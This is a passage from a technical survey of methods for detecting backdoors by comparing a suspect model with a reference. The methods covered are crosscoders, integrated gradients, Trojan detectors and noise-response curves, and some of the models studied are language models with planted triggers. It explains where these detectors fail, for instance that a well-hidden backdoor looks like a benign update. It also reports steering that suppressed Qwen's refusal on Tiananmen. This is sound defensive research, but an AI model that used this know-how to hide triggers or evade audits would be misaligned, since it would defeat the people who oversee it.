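$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\| (h^S - h^R) - \sum_{j \notin \text{shared}} f_j\, (d_j^S - d_j^R) \right\|^2.$$

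In the dictionary, 20% of the features are reserved for what the two models share and are left out of the sum, so only the remaining features can explain the difference. About a tenth of the training text is the two models' own answers to general prompts, because a fine-tuned model's answers tend to bring out what it has learned.

The researchers tested this on ten organisms of the same four types as in the ADL tests. They counted a crosscoder as successful on an organism if one of its three most suspect-specific features was most active on relevant text and changed the behaviour when they steered with it. The new crosscoder succeeded on all ten, an earlier design with reserved shared features on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders on at most five. The new crosscoder's results were about as informative as those of ADL, except on the cat model, where ADL did better. The training data included the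 organisms' own fine-tuning data where available. An auditor would usually lack this data, but leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.

A method designed to emphasise differences this strongly might produce false ones. To check for this, Kassem and colleagues trained it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the relative norms outside the shared part stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so no feature looked exclusive to either copy. This is reassuring, but the test is easy because the difference between two identical models is zero on every input. Comparing a model with a harmless fine-tune of it would be a more useful control.

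### Models with different architectures

A crosscoder learns separate directions for each model, so the two models' activations can differ in size. Jiralerspong and Bricken used this to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, after matching up the models' different tokens. An ordinary crosscoder tends to learn shared features, because a feature that both models share reduces the reconstruction error for both. In their ordinary crosscoder, the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of 0.888, which corresponds to a vector about eight times as long in Llama as in Qwen. The average was 0.165 for the 500 most specific to Qwen, and no feature was entirely exclusive to either model.

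Their dedicated feature crosscoder divides the dictionary into three parts in advance: shared features $C$, features for model A only and features for model B only. Apart from an auxiliary term, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\| h^A - \sum_{j \in A \cup C} f_j\, d_j^A \Big\|^2 + \Big\| h^B - \sum_{j \in B \cup C} f_j\, d_j^B \Big\|^2.$$

Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026), a general-audience account of the project, compares the ordinary crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that has to translate every word. Such a dictionary would match the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, with "disorientation". The new version of the crosscoder is like a dictionary with separate sections for words that exist in only one language.

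By design, a feature in the Llama section has no vector in Qwen, so its relative norm is no longer evidence that the feature is exclusive to Llama. As an independent check, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each feature, and steered both models with the result. A language model then rated how similar the effects were. The effects failed to carry over more often for features from the dedicated sections than for the most one-sided features from an ordinary crosscoder. In simulations with known answers, the dedicated version also found more of the exclusive concepts, but usually produced more false positives.

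Steering showed what some of the features do. When the researchers suppressed the Communist Party feature, Qwen discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, a subject it normally refuses to discuss. When they strengthened it, the model wrote propaganda. They also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model and found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening this feature made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When the researchers suppressed it, the model attempted song lyrics but mostly made them up.

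The copyright feature is better evidence that the method can find something nobody was looking for, because earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political features. The researchers chose which features to report by filtering for explanations that sounded concerning. Anthropic says that one comparison can produce thousands of exclusive features, few of which may matter for safety, and that the method does not show whether a developer deliberately trained the model to behave a certain way. Anthropic had not yet tried the method on frontier models.

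Jiralerspong and Bricken also report trouble in preliminary experiments on a base model and its fine-tune, so the dedicated version isn't an obvious improvement for an auditor who has the suspect model's base model.

### Why the evidence is inconsistent

Most of these methods use one layer, usually the middle one, because researchers expect it to hold the richest representations. The auditor can't know in advance whether that layer is right for a particular behaviour, and published scores can obscure this difficulty. Szablewski and colleagues report the best result among two or three layers, and the token scores for ADL come from the best of the positions examined. An auditor who doesn't already know the behaviour can't tell which layer or position is best. The ADL agent's grades are fairer in this respect, because the agent received the results for all five positions.

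The choice of text matters at least as much. A crosscoder learns features only from the activations in its training data, so it is unlikely to learn a feature for a trigger that never appears there. ADL avoids this problem only if the fine-tuning has affected activations on unrelated text. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the auditor instead fine-tunes a reference model to match the suspect's activations and looks for groups of inputs on which the two still diverge. However, the auditor must think of the right group and fine-tune a new reference for every suspect. A divergence on politically sensitive questions also doesn't show that anybody installed the behaviour on purpose.

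Features also vary between training runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoder on Llama and Qwen five times, changing the random seed or the size of the exclusive sections. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs and American exceptionalism in four. Narrower features, such as one about Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in two or three. Some features are easy to describe but have no consistent effect. For example, steering with a Qwen feature related to the Falun Gong religious movement did not reliably change the answers. An auditor who trains a single crosscoder could miss a real feature or spend time on one that has no consistent effect.

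Separately trained twins are the hardest case, because their activations have no common set of directions. Suppose one twin represents "truck" along (1, 0) and the other along (0, 1). Both represent it equally strongly, yet subtracting the activations gives (1, −1), which is longer than either vector. ADL therefore makes no sense for twins. A crosscoder can learn that the two directions correspond, but it may also label a feature as exclusive to one twin because the other spreads the same concept over several directions. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that "exclusive" refers to the representation and that the other model may well know the concept. In the triangle exercise, the first attempt at a shared dictionary found almost no overlap between the twins, so nearly every feature would have looked suspicious. Training a crosscoder on two clean twins would show how many exclusive features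 a change of seed alone produces. Kassem and colleagues' test on identical copies can't measure this, because the copies share a seed.

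## Attributing predictions with integrated gradients

An attribution method divides one output of a network, such as the "truck" logit for a particular picture, among the features of the input. For a picture, this gives a map with a number for every pixel value. Image classifiers receive pixels in a fixed order, so an auditor can compare how two networks use them even if the networks' hidden units and activations don't correspond.

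The gradient at the picture itself seems a natural measure, but it fails where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x).$$

As x rises from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. But the function is flat above x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is 0 and attributes none of the rise to x. A working backdoor can cause the same problem. Once the red triangle has pushed the probability of "truck" close to 1, small changes to the triangle's pixels hardly affect that probability.

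Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input $x$. The attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \alpha (x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the integral is 0.5. The attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the increase in the output.

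This agreement always holds, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the slope of $f$ along the line is the sum of $(x_i - x'_i)\,\partial f / \partial x_i$ over all features, and integrating the slope gives the total change in $f$.

The method also gives the same attributions for any two networks that compute the same function, because its formula uses only the function's gradients. Shuffling a network's hidden units therefore doesn't change the attributions.

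### A backdoor with two input features

A network with two inputs is enough to show what the method can detect. Let $x_1$ be the ordinary evidence for a class, and let $x_2$ be a feature that is 0 in ordinary inputs and 1 when the trigger is present. The reference and the suspect are

$$f_R(x) = x_1, \qquad f_S(x) = x_1 + 10 \max(0,\, x_2 - 0.9).$$

The two networks agree on every ordinary input. When the trigger is present, the suspect's output is higher by 1. The table gives the attributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ in three cases.

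| Baseline | Input | Reference | Suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | clean, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 0) | triggered, (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | clean, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |

In the first row, $x_2$ stays at 0 along the whole line, so the backdoor never activates and the two maps are the same. In the second row, $x_2$ rises from 0 to 1. The suspect's gradient for $x_2$ is 0 until the last tenth of the line, where it is 10, so the attribution for $x_2$ is 10 × 0.1 = 1. The attributions add up to 2, which is the suspect's output for this input.

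The baseline in the third row contains the trigger. The line starts where the backdoor is active and leaves that region a tenth of the way along. Since $x_2$ falls by 1, its attribution is −1, which is the drop in output from removing the trigger. An auditor would see the backdoor in a clean input's attributions only after putting the trigger into the baseline.

An integrated gradients map therefore describes one prediction along one line, from the baseline to the input. A developer or an attacker could change the network's behaviour everywhere else without changing the map. If an auditor has only ordinary inputs and an ordinary baseline, the lines between them may all miss the region where the hidden behaviour appears.

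### Adding up the gradients in steps

For a real network, nobody can solve the integral exactly, so the auditor approximates it:

1. Divide the line from the baseline to the input into $m$ equal steps.
2. Compute the gradient at the end of each step, that is, at $x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')$ for $k = 1, \dots, m$.
3. Average the gradients and multiply each feature's average by $x_i - x'_i$.
4. Add up the attributions and compare the total with $f(x) - f(x')$.

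The difference in the last step is called the completeness gap. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 integration steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they recommend using more if the error is larger.

Integrated gradients needs many steps when a network has a sharp threshold, as the suspect does. With four steps from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the auditor computes gradients at $x_2$ = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The gradient for $x_2$ is 0 at the first three points and 10 at the last, so the average is 2.5. The attributions add up to 3.5 instead of 2, a completeness gap of 1.5.

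Taking the gradient at the midpoint of each step does even worse here. The last midpoint is 0.875, just short of the threshold, so $x_2$ gets an attribution of 0 even though the input contains the trigger. Only the completeness gap, now −1, reveals the error. With $m$ steps and gradients taken at the end of each, the error in this example is always smaller than 10/m, so 100 steps are enough to keep it within 5% of the total.

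An auditor comparing two models should compute the gap for both. The reference in the example is a straight line, so it has no gap with any number of steps. An auditor who tests only the reference to choose the number of steps could mistake an error in the suspect's map for a difference between the models.

### The choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and has an output close to zero, so that the map divides the prediction itself among the parts of the input. They suggest a black image for object recognition and an all-zero embedding for text (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network). A low output alone isn't enough. A picture of a microscope could be altered slightly so that its "elephant" score is zero, but a map computed from that baseline could contain artefacts of the alteration.

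The usual black baseline can hide a backdoor trigger. Any feature with the same value in the baseline and the input gets zero attribution, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. If the trigger is a black square, all of its pixels therefore get zero. In the red triangle, only the red values can receive attribution, because pure red has no green or blue. A black image also contains every possible black square, so it may activate the backdoor. A simple precaution is to run both models on the baseline before computing any maps and see whether their outputs differ.

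Using several baselines reduces the dependence on one arbitrary choice. The variant called expected gradients averages over baselines from a distribution $D$:

$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)} \left[ (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \alpha (x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i} \right].$$

The baselines are usually drawn from the training data, which keeps them similar to real inputs. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that completeness still holds in a modified form when the baselines are random. The attributions then add up to the output for the input minus the mean output for the baselines.

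In the two-feature example, expected gradients with clean baselines would still give $x_2$ an attribution of 0 on every clean input. If the auditor had the poisoned training data and 20% of it contained the trigger, the average would be −0.2. Random-noise baselines, with $x_2$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, would give −0.05. They can reveal this backdoor without the auditor knowing the trigger only because the trigger is a single number. If a backdoor needed thirty pixel values all above 0.9, a random baseline would activate it about once in $10^{30}$ tries.

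### Subtracting one map from the other

The most direct comparison is to compute a map for each model and subtract. Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients is linear, which means that

$$\text{IG}_i(f_S) - \text{IG}_i(f_R) = \text{IG}_i(f_S - f_R),$$

provided that the auditor uses the same input, baseline and output class for both. Subtracting the maps therefore divides up the difference between the two models' outputs. By completeness, the difference map adds up to

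$$\left[f_S(x) - f_R(x)\right] - \left[f_S(x') - f_R(x')\right].$$

If the models give the same logit for the picture and the same logit for the baseline, the differences in attribution sum to zero. The attributions of individual pixels can still differ, as long as the positive and negative differences cancel. Twins will have many such differences, because a change of seed alone can lead one network to rely on a wheel and the other on a windscreen.

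Hemmat and Fatemi (*Delta-Audit*, 2025) propose this kind of subtraction as a routine check whenever a developer updates a model. In their experiments they used occlusion, a simpler attribution method that sets one feature at a time to its baseline value and records how far the output falls. They tested five classical kinds of model, such as random forests and logistic regression, on three small datasets with 13 to 64 features. For each combination of model and dataset they compared three pairs of versions, making 45 comparisons in total. None of the models was a neural network or had a planted backdoor.

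They describe each difference map with several measures:

- **Magnitude** is the sum of the absolute differences over all features.
- **Rank overlap** compares the ten most important features of each version. It is 1 if the two sets are identical.
- **Conservation error** is the average distance between the sum of the attribution differences and the actual difference in output.
- **Coupling** is the correlation, across inputs, between the magnitude of the attribution difference and the size of the output difference.

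Changing the kernel of a support vector machine (the function it uses to compare examples) gave a coupling of 0.998 on a breast cancer dataset. Random forests had the largest average magnitude, 36.2, compared with 4.2 for logistic regression. Part of that difference is probably due to scale, because the researchers used log-odds as the output, and these become extremely large when a forest assigns a probability of exactly 1.

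Five pairs had a rank overlap of 1 and a conservation error of 0, which Hemmat and Fatemi count as a success. But in these pairs the update seems to have left the model's predictions unchanged, as when a different search algorithm finds the same nearest neighbours. If both versions compute the same function, every difference is zero, so the error must be zero.

The conservation error is more informative when features interact. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), occluding either feature lowers the output by 1, so the attributions add up to 2 although the output is 1. Integrated gradients gives each feature 0.5. Hemmat and Fatemi therefore advise switching to integrated gradients when the error is high. Even with integrated gradients, the error as they define it would be zero only if both versions gave the same output for the baseline.

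The paper's rule for identifying benign updates would be risky to use on a suspect model. It treats an update as safe to deploy if the magnitude is in the lowest quarter, rank overlap is above 0.9, coupling is below 0.2 and the conservation error is about zero. On clean inputs, the two-feature suspect has a magnitude of 0, perfect rank overlap and no conservation error (coupling is undefined because nothing varies), so a well-hidden backdoor would look like the safest kind of update. The experiments also used one fixed random seed, so they don't show how much two maps differ when only the seed changes, which an auditor working with twins would need to know.

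### Classifying models by their attributions

Attributions on clean inputs can still reveal a backdoor if the trigger shares parts of the network with ordinary features. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (Sikka, Sur et al., 2020) describes a detector based on this idea, built as part of TrojAI. The detector attributes outputs to neurons in the last hidden layer instead of to pixels, and does so for classes the model did not predict. For example, if the hidden target class is "truck", it identifies which neurons contribute to the "truck" score of a picture of a cat.

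One backdoor detector relies on the finding that neurons responsible for the trigger's effect also tend to have high attributions for the target class on clean pictures. For each class, it ranks the neurons by attribution and sets more and more of them to twice the layer's maximum activation while recording the model's accuracy. Accuracy usually collapses after a few neurons in a backdoored model, because they switch the backdoor on, but falls more gradually in a clean model. A second network, trained on the accuracy curves of many labelled models, then decides whether the model has a backdoor.

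The table gives the AUROC for four collections of image classifiers, half of them backdoored. Neural Cleanse, in the last column, is a well-known method that searches for the trigger directly.

| Collection | Models | Integrated gradients | Gradient × activation | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 810 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| TrojAI round 1 | 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
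| TrojAI round 2 | 1,104 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| TrojAI round 3 | 1,008 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Integrated gradients had little advantage over multiplying each activation by its gradient, except in round 3. That round used models trained to resist adversarial examples, and Sikka and colleagues suspect that this training makes the simpler method less effective.

Results also depended on the type of attack. In round 2, the AUROC was 0.95 when the trigger changed the answer for pictures of every class, but 0.63 when it worked on only two classes and 0.55 when it worked on one. It was 0.83 for polygon-shaped triggers and 0.65 for triggers that apply a colour filter to the whole picture. This method would therefore do little better than chance at detecting an attack that causes only one kind of road sign to be misread.

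The backdoor in the two-feature suspect has its own hidden unit, max(0, $x_2$ − 0.9), which is 0 on every clean input. With a baseline of zero, that unit gets no attribution and ranks at the bottom. So the detector depends on backdoor training having reused neurons that ordinary pictures also activate. It also needs hundreds of labelled models, since Sikka and colleagues trained it on 80% of each collection.

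Reese and colleagues describe another TrojAI detector, which did much better on agents trained by reinforcement learning to move around a small world containing lava. For a set of clean situations, it computes the gradients of the agent's action scores and its estimate of how good its situation is, with respect to what the agent observes. A network trained on labelled agents then classifies the agent from these gradients. The detector's AUROC was 0.99, and 0.98 in a second version of the world with no further tuning.

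Reese and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent standing near lava. In the clean agent, some observations count strongly against stepping into the lava, but these negative attributions are missing in the backdoored agent, even without the trigger. The backdoor had apparently disturbed how the agent normally judges danger, and a backdoor without this side effect would be harder to find. The detector uses plain gradients, so its success is weak evidence about whether integrating them would help.

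### Flagging inputs that contain a trigger

If a triggered input does reach the suspect, attribution is much easier, as the second row of the two-feature table shows. *MISA* (Kiourti, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses attribution to monitor an image classifier while people are using it. The paper defines the method with integrated gradients, but its experiments used a related technique, DeepSHAP.

The monitor first computes an attribution map for the incoming picture and its predicted class. A statistical model trained only on maps of clean pictures then tests whether this map is unusual. If it is, the monitor cuts out the pixels whose attribution is more than two standard deviations above the mean and pastes them onto 100 clean pictures of other classes. If the network then assigns at least half of these pictures to the class it predicted for the original, the monitor reports a trigger.

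The last stage is essential because the statistical model alone flagged about 70% of clean pictures. With the pasting test, the monitor caught 97% of triggered pictures when each model had one fixed trigger, and wrongly flagged 15.5% of clean ones. These are averages over models for four datasets. Results differed widely between datasets, with a false-positive rate of 0.5% for handwritten digits and 27.7% for pictures of clothing.

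With a false-positive rate of 15.5%, only about one alarm in 160 would be real if one picture in a thousand contained the trigger. Computing the attributions also made each prediction about 91 times slower.

Pixel maps reveal only some triggers. Using these maps alone, the monitor detected 93.6% of triggered pictures when the trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel square, but only 0.3% for colour filters and none for smooth patterns spread over the whole picture. Kiourti and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with the activations of each hidden layer instead of pixels, which raised the detection rate to 94% for colour filters and 98.8% for smooth patterns. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, as it does when an auditor compares activations. On a set of traffic-sign models, the monitor detected 98.9% of triggered pictures using layer 12 alone and 0.2% using layer 20.

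An auditor can't use the monitor to identify which of two models has a backdoor unless a triggered picture appears. Using hidden layers, the monitor flagged 14.7% of clean pictures on clean models, which is within the range for backdoored models. When it detects a trigger, it also produces a patch that the auditor can try on the reference model. If the patch changes the suspect model's answers but not the reference model's, that is far better evidence than an unusual attribution map.

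### Whether the maps point to a planted trigger

Attribution maps are usually hard to check because nobody knows which pixels a network uses. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a map that looks wrong could result from a flaw in either the model or the attribution method. A planted trigger removes much of this uncertainty, since the experimenter knows which pixels changed the answer.

*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) tests attribution methods on backdoored models. Its benchmark, BackX, computes an attribution map for a picture containing the trigger, then replaces the highest-ranked pixels with those from the clean picture. If the map is accurate, replacing a few pixels should remove the trigger and restore the right answer. BackX also measures trigger recall, the share of the trigger's pixels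 that are among the highest-ranked.

The study tested nine methods on three image datasets. Four integrate gradients along a path, three use gradients more directly, and two produce coarse heat maps from the network's hidden layers. The path and gradient methods generally located the trigger better than the heat maps. Gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10, while path methods did best on traffic signs and were more consistent across datasets. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many copies of an image, each with different Gaussian noise added, was one of the strongest methods.

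Every method was better at lowering the score of the attacker's class than at restoring the score of the correct class. Pixels with high attribution can therefore be enough to break the backdoor even if they don't cover the whole trigger.

Some practical choices changed the results considerably. Path methods worked better on logits than on probabilities, though the difference shrank as the number of classes grew. Gradient methods worked better when Yang and colleagues ignored the sign of each attribution, but for path methods the benefit varied by dataset. An auditor comparing two models should fix these settings in advance to avoid chance findings.

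More visible triggers were not easier to locate. Yang and colleagues suggest that the network can learn an obvious trigger without adjusting its weights very precisely. The share of poisoned training pictures also made little difference, whereas the AUROC of Sikka and colleagues' detector fell from 0.78 to 0.62 when the share was below 29%. The two tasks are quite different, though. BackX supplies a triggered picture and the attacker's class, so good results show that attribution can locate a trigger in a picture that an auditor already has reason to suspect, but not that it can find one from clean pictures.

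### What a correct map leaves out

Completeness is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. With a single feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the attribution must be $f(1) - f(0)$, whatever happens in between. Take

$$f(x) = x \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2.$$

Both $f$ and $g$ are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so x gets an attribution of 1 in each. But if x rises slightly above 1, $f$ increases and $g$ decreases. An auditor therefore can't predict from the attribution alone whether a small increase in x would raise or lower a model's output.

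Triggers with several parts cause a related problem. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, $x_1$ is the smaller number, so integrated gradients assigns the entire output to $x_1$ and none to $x_2$, even though setting $x_2$ to 0 would make the output 0. If a backdoor requires two features together, the map may show only one of them, and an auditor who tests that feature alone will not activate the backdoor. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features or the network's logic.

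A map can also look convincing for reasons unrelated to the model. In a sanity check, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers, or trained it on random labels, and checked whether the maps changed. According to Hemmat and Fatemi, the results showed that some maps are insensitive to the model or the data. They also cite experiments in which researchers removed the features that a method ranked highest and then retrained the model. For many methods, this did not remove the evidence that mattered.

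Yang and colleagues object that a network with random weights is a different function, so a change in its map is hard to interpret. That is a fair criticism of the check as a benchmark, but it is still a sensible precaution. With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ tends to give bright pixels larger attributions in any network, trained or not, so the outline of the object may appear in every map. Clean twins are also a useful control. If their difference map also has a bright patch in the upper left corner, the patch in the suspect's map is not evidence of a triangle.

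### Attribution for language models

Most of these detectors date from 2020 and 2021 and were designed for image classifiers that are tiny by current standards, but integrated gradients needs little change to work on text. The auditor computes an attribution for each number in a token's embedding, then adds these up to get one value for the token.

Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients in 2017 to map which words influenced a small network that decides what kind of answer a question requires. The maps mostly highlighted sensible phrases, such as "how many" for questions that ask for a number. They also showed that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, though nobody had planted that association. Reese and colleagues call such accidental shortcuts natural Trojans and note that they make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from one that has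 been attacked. A map that highlights a strange word therefore can't establish that the word is a deliberate trigger.

Attribution maps are harder to compute for more complex networks. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 steps per output token for a translation system of the time. Someone auditing a language model must also choose which of the many thousands of possible next tokens to attribute.

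The earlier comparisons can help with this choice. If comparing outputs shows that "whale" has become more likely, the auditor can take the prompts with the largest increase and attribute the difference in the "whale" logit to their words. If "Mozart" and "symphony" receive the highest attributions, the auditor has a candidate for the trigger. This approach is untested and would need at least some prompts about music.

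Recent research on backdoors in language models also uses activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. This is more direct than attribution, which estimates a component's influence from gradients without changing the component. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) used patching to study models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters that switch to another language when the input contains a trigger. The models acquired these backdoors during their initial training on general text, not during later fine-tuning.

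They looked for the attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) that process the trigger and those that normally determine the output language. The ten most important heads of each kind had between three and six in common, an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43 when the number of shared heads is divided by the number of distinct heads. The trigger largely relied on parts that the model already used to choose a language.

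Sikka and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers, where trigger neurons also responded to ordinary pictures. An auditor might therefore be able to detect a backdoor's components without the trigger, since ordinary text activates them too. But the components are also harder to recognise as suspicious, because most of the same heads would do the same ordinary work in a clean model.

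## Measuring how each model responds to Gaussian noise

A gradient describes only how a network responds to tiny changes. An auditor can also measure how it responds to larger ones by adding Gaussian noise as strong as necessary.

The auditor adds noise $\sigma\eta$ to a model's inputs, activations or weights, where $\eta$ is a list of random numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Each choice of where to add the noise tests a different hypothesis.

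| Noise added to | Hypothesis | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The backdoor has made the network easy to push towards one particular answer | Outputs |
| Activations | Noise disrupts the internal state behind the hidden behaviour before it disrupts ordinary abilities | Changing activations as the model runs |
| Weights | A behaviour added late in training is more fragile than what the model learned earlier | Changing the weights |

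The auditor can't shift a language model's input tokens by a small random amount, so the auditor adds noise to the model's embeddings, later activations or weights instead.

### From noise levels to a distance between curves

The general procedure is the same in all three cases:

1. Choose a set of test inputs and a score, such as accuracy.
2. Choose a range of noise levels, from zero up to the point where both models fail.
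3. At each level, draw the noise several times and test both models with every draw.
4. Average the scores at each level, which gives a response curve for each model, $A_S(\sigma)$ and $A_R(\sigma)$.
5. Compute a distance between the curves, for instance the average gap over $m$ noise levels:

$$D = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \left| A_S(\sigma_k) - A_R(\sigma_k) \right|.$$

Suppose both models have an accuracy of 94% without noise. At three noise levels, the suspect scores 90%, 70% and 30%, and the reference scores 91%, 76% and 38%. The gaps are 1, 6 and 8 points, so the distance, which is the average gap, is 5 points. To judge whether that is large, the auditor needs the distance between two clean twins. The auditor should also keep the score from each noise draw, because an effect that appears in only one draw out of ten almost disappears in the average.

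Curves for input noise depend only on the function that a network computes. Curves for weight noise also depend on how the network stores that function. Take a network with two weights,

$$f(x) = w_2 \max(0,\, w_1 x).$$

The network $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$ computes the same function with both weights equal to 1 as with $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$. But if the auditor adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each weight, the output at $x = 1$ has a standard deviation of about 0.07 with the first pair of weights and 0.5 with the second. Two separately trained networks can therefore have different weight-noise curves for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. The problem is much smaller when the auditor compares a suspect model with its base model.

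### Why input noise rarely sets off a trigger

Random noise is unlikely to activate a backdoor by accident, for the same reason as the random baselines in integrated gradients. Suppose a backdoor reacts when a pixel that is normally 0 exceeds 0.9. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 has to reach three standard deviations to do this, which happens with probability 0.00135, or about once in 741 draws. If the trigger consists of ten such pixels and the noise is independent for each, all ten pass the threshold together with probability

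$$0.00135^{10} \approx 2 \times 10^{-29}.$$

Testing a billion noisy pictures every second since the Big Bang would have had less than a 1% chance of activating this backdoor even once.

Even with a single trigger feature, the average response barely changes. In the previous section's two-feature example, the suspect adds $10 \max(0, x_2 - 0.9)$ to the reference's output. With noise of 0.3 on a clean input, this raises its average output by about 0.001, while the noise on $x_1$ moves both outputs by 0.3. An auditor who drew separate noise for each model would need more than half a million draws to detect the difference. If both models receive the same noise, their outputs are identical unless the noise activates the backdoor, which happens in about one draw in 741. Sharing the draws requires no extra computation, so an auditor should always do it for input noise.

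A hidden unit may add up nine trigger pixels and react when the sum exceeds 8.1, rather than check each pixel against its own threshold, which real networks don't usually do. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 per pixel will still almost never activate this unit, because the sum has a standard deviation of 0.9 and the threshold is nine standard deviations away. With a standard deviation of 10 per pixel, the sum has a standard deviation of 30, and 39% of draws exceed the threshold if nothing clips the pixel values. Noise strong enough to hide the picture completely may therefore activate a backdoor that moderate noise would not.

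### Random noise and the fast gradient sign method

Random noise is also an inefficient way to change a network's output, because most of its effects cancel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2014, avoids this by choosing the direction. It computes the gradient of the error $L$ with respect to the input and moves every pixel value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever increases the error:

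$$x_i \to x_i + \varepsilon\, \text{sign}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right).$$

For small changes, the effect on any output is roughly the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient $g_i$. FGSM gives every term in this sum the same sign, so the total is $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. With random noise of standard deviation $\varepsilon$, the effect averages zero and has a typical size of $\varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$.

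If the gradient is (3, −4) and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, FGSM raises the error by 0.07, while random noise changes it by about 0.05 and is as likely to lower it as to raise it. The gap is small because there are only two inputs. With $n$ inputs, FGSM's effect is larger by a factor of at most $n / \sqrt{n} = \sqrt{n}$, which it reaches when all the gradients are equal in size. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, this limit is about 55. If the output depended equally on 30 of those values and not at all on the others, the factor would be about 5.5.

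A network that tolerates random noise well can still fail under a directed change of the same size, and two networks with the same noise curve may differ a great deal under FGSM. In the triangle exercise, adding noise to the pictures identified the poisoned network with an accuracy of only 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Adversarial examples did better.

FGSM also has a weakness, because it uses the gradient at the clean picture. In the two-feature suspect, the gradient for $x_2$ is 0 on clean inputs, so FGSM doesn't move $x_2$, however large $\varepsilon$ is. Random noise occasionally pushes $x_2$ past the threshold, but this advantage disappears quickly as the number of thresholds in the trigger grows. Neither method would find a trigger with ten separate thresholds.

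### Titration curves for backdoored classifiers

The best case for input noise comes from Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020), in *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*. They measure how often a network becomes confident about noisy pictures, instead of how often it is right. For a noise level $\sigma$ and a confidence threshold $\gamma$, their score is

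$$T_\sigma^\gamma = \text{the share of noisy pictures whose highest class probability exceeds } \gamma.$$

Erichson and colleagues call the plot of this score against $\sigma$ a titration curve, after the chemical procedure of adding a solution little by little until a reaction occurs. The curve rises slowly for a clean network but quickly towards 1 for a backdoored one, because under strong noise the backdoored network confidently assigns nearly every picture to the attacker's target class, which they describe as a sink.

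They tested small image classifiers with a 3-by-3-pixel patch as the trigger. The table gives the share of pure-noise images that each network classified with a confidence above 0.95. The last two rows use CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

| Pictures and network | Noise level | Clean network | Backdoored networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, LeNet | 4 | 11.1% | 65.9–96.6% |
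| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10 | 18.9% | 93.6–99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 30 | 0.4% | 96.0–99.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 100 | 0.0% | 98.8–99.9% |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet | 6 | 0.3% | 43.6–99.9% |

Another 15 networks had a watermark over the whole picture as the trigger, and all of them scored 100%. Each test took less than two seconds, compared with about 1.3 hours for Neural Cleanse. The test also needed no pictures, since noise alone gave nearly the same curves as noise added to real pictures. This is unsurprising, given that the noise had a standard deviation between 4 and 100, while the trigger pixels had an intensity between 0.5 and 2.

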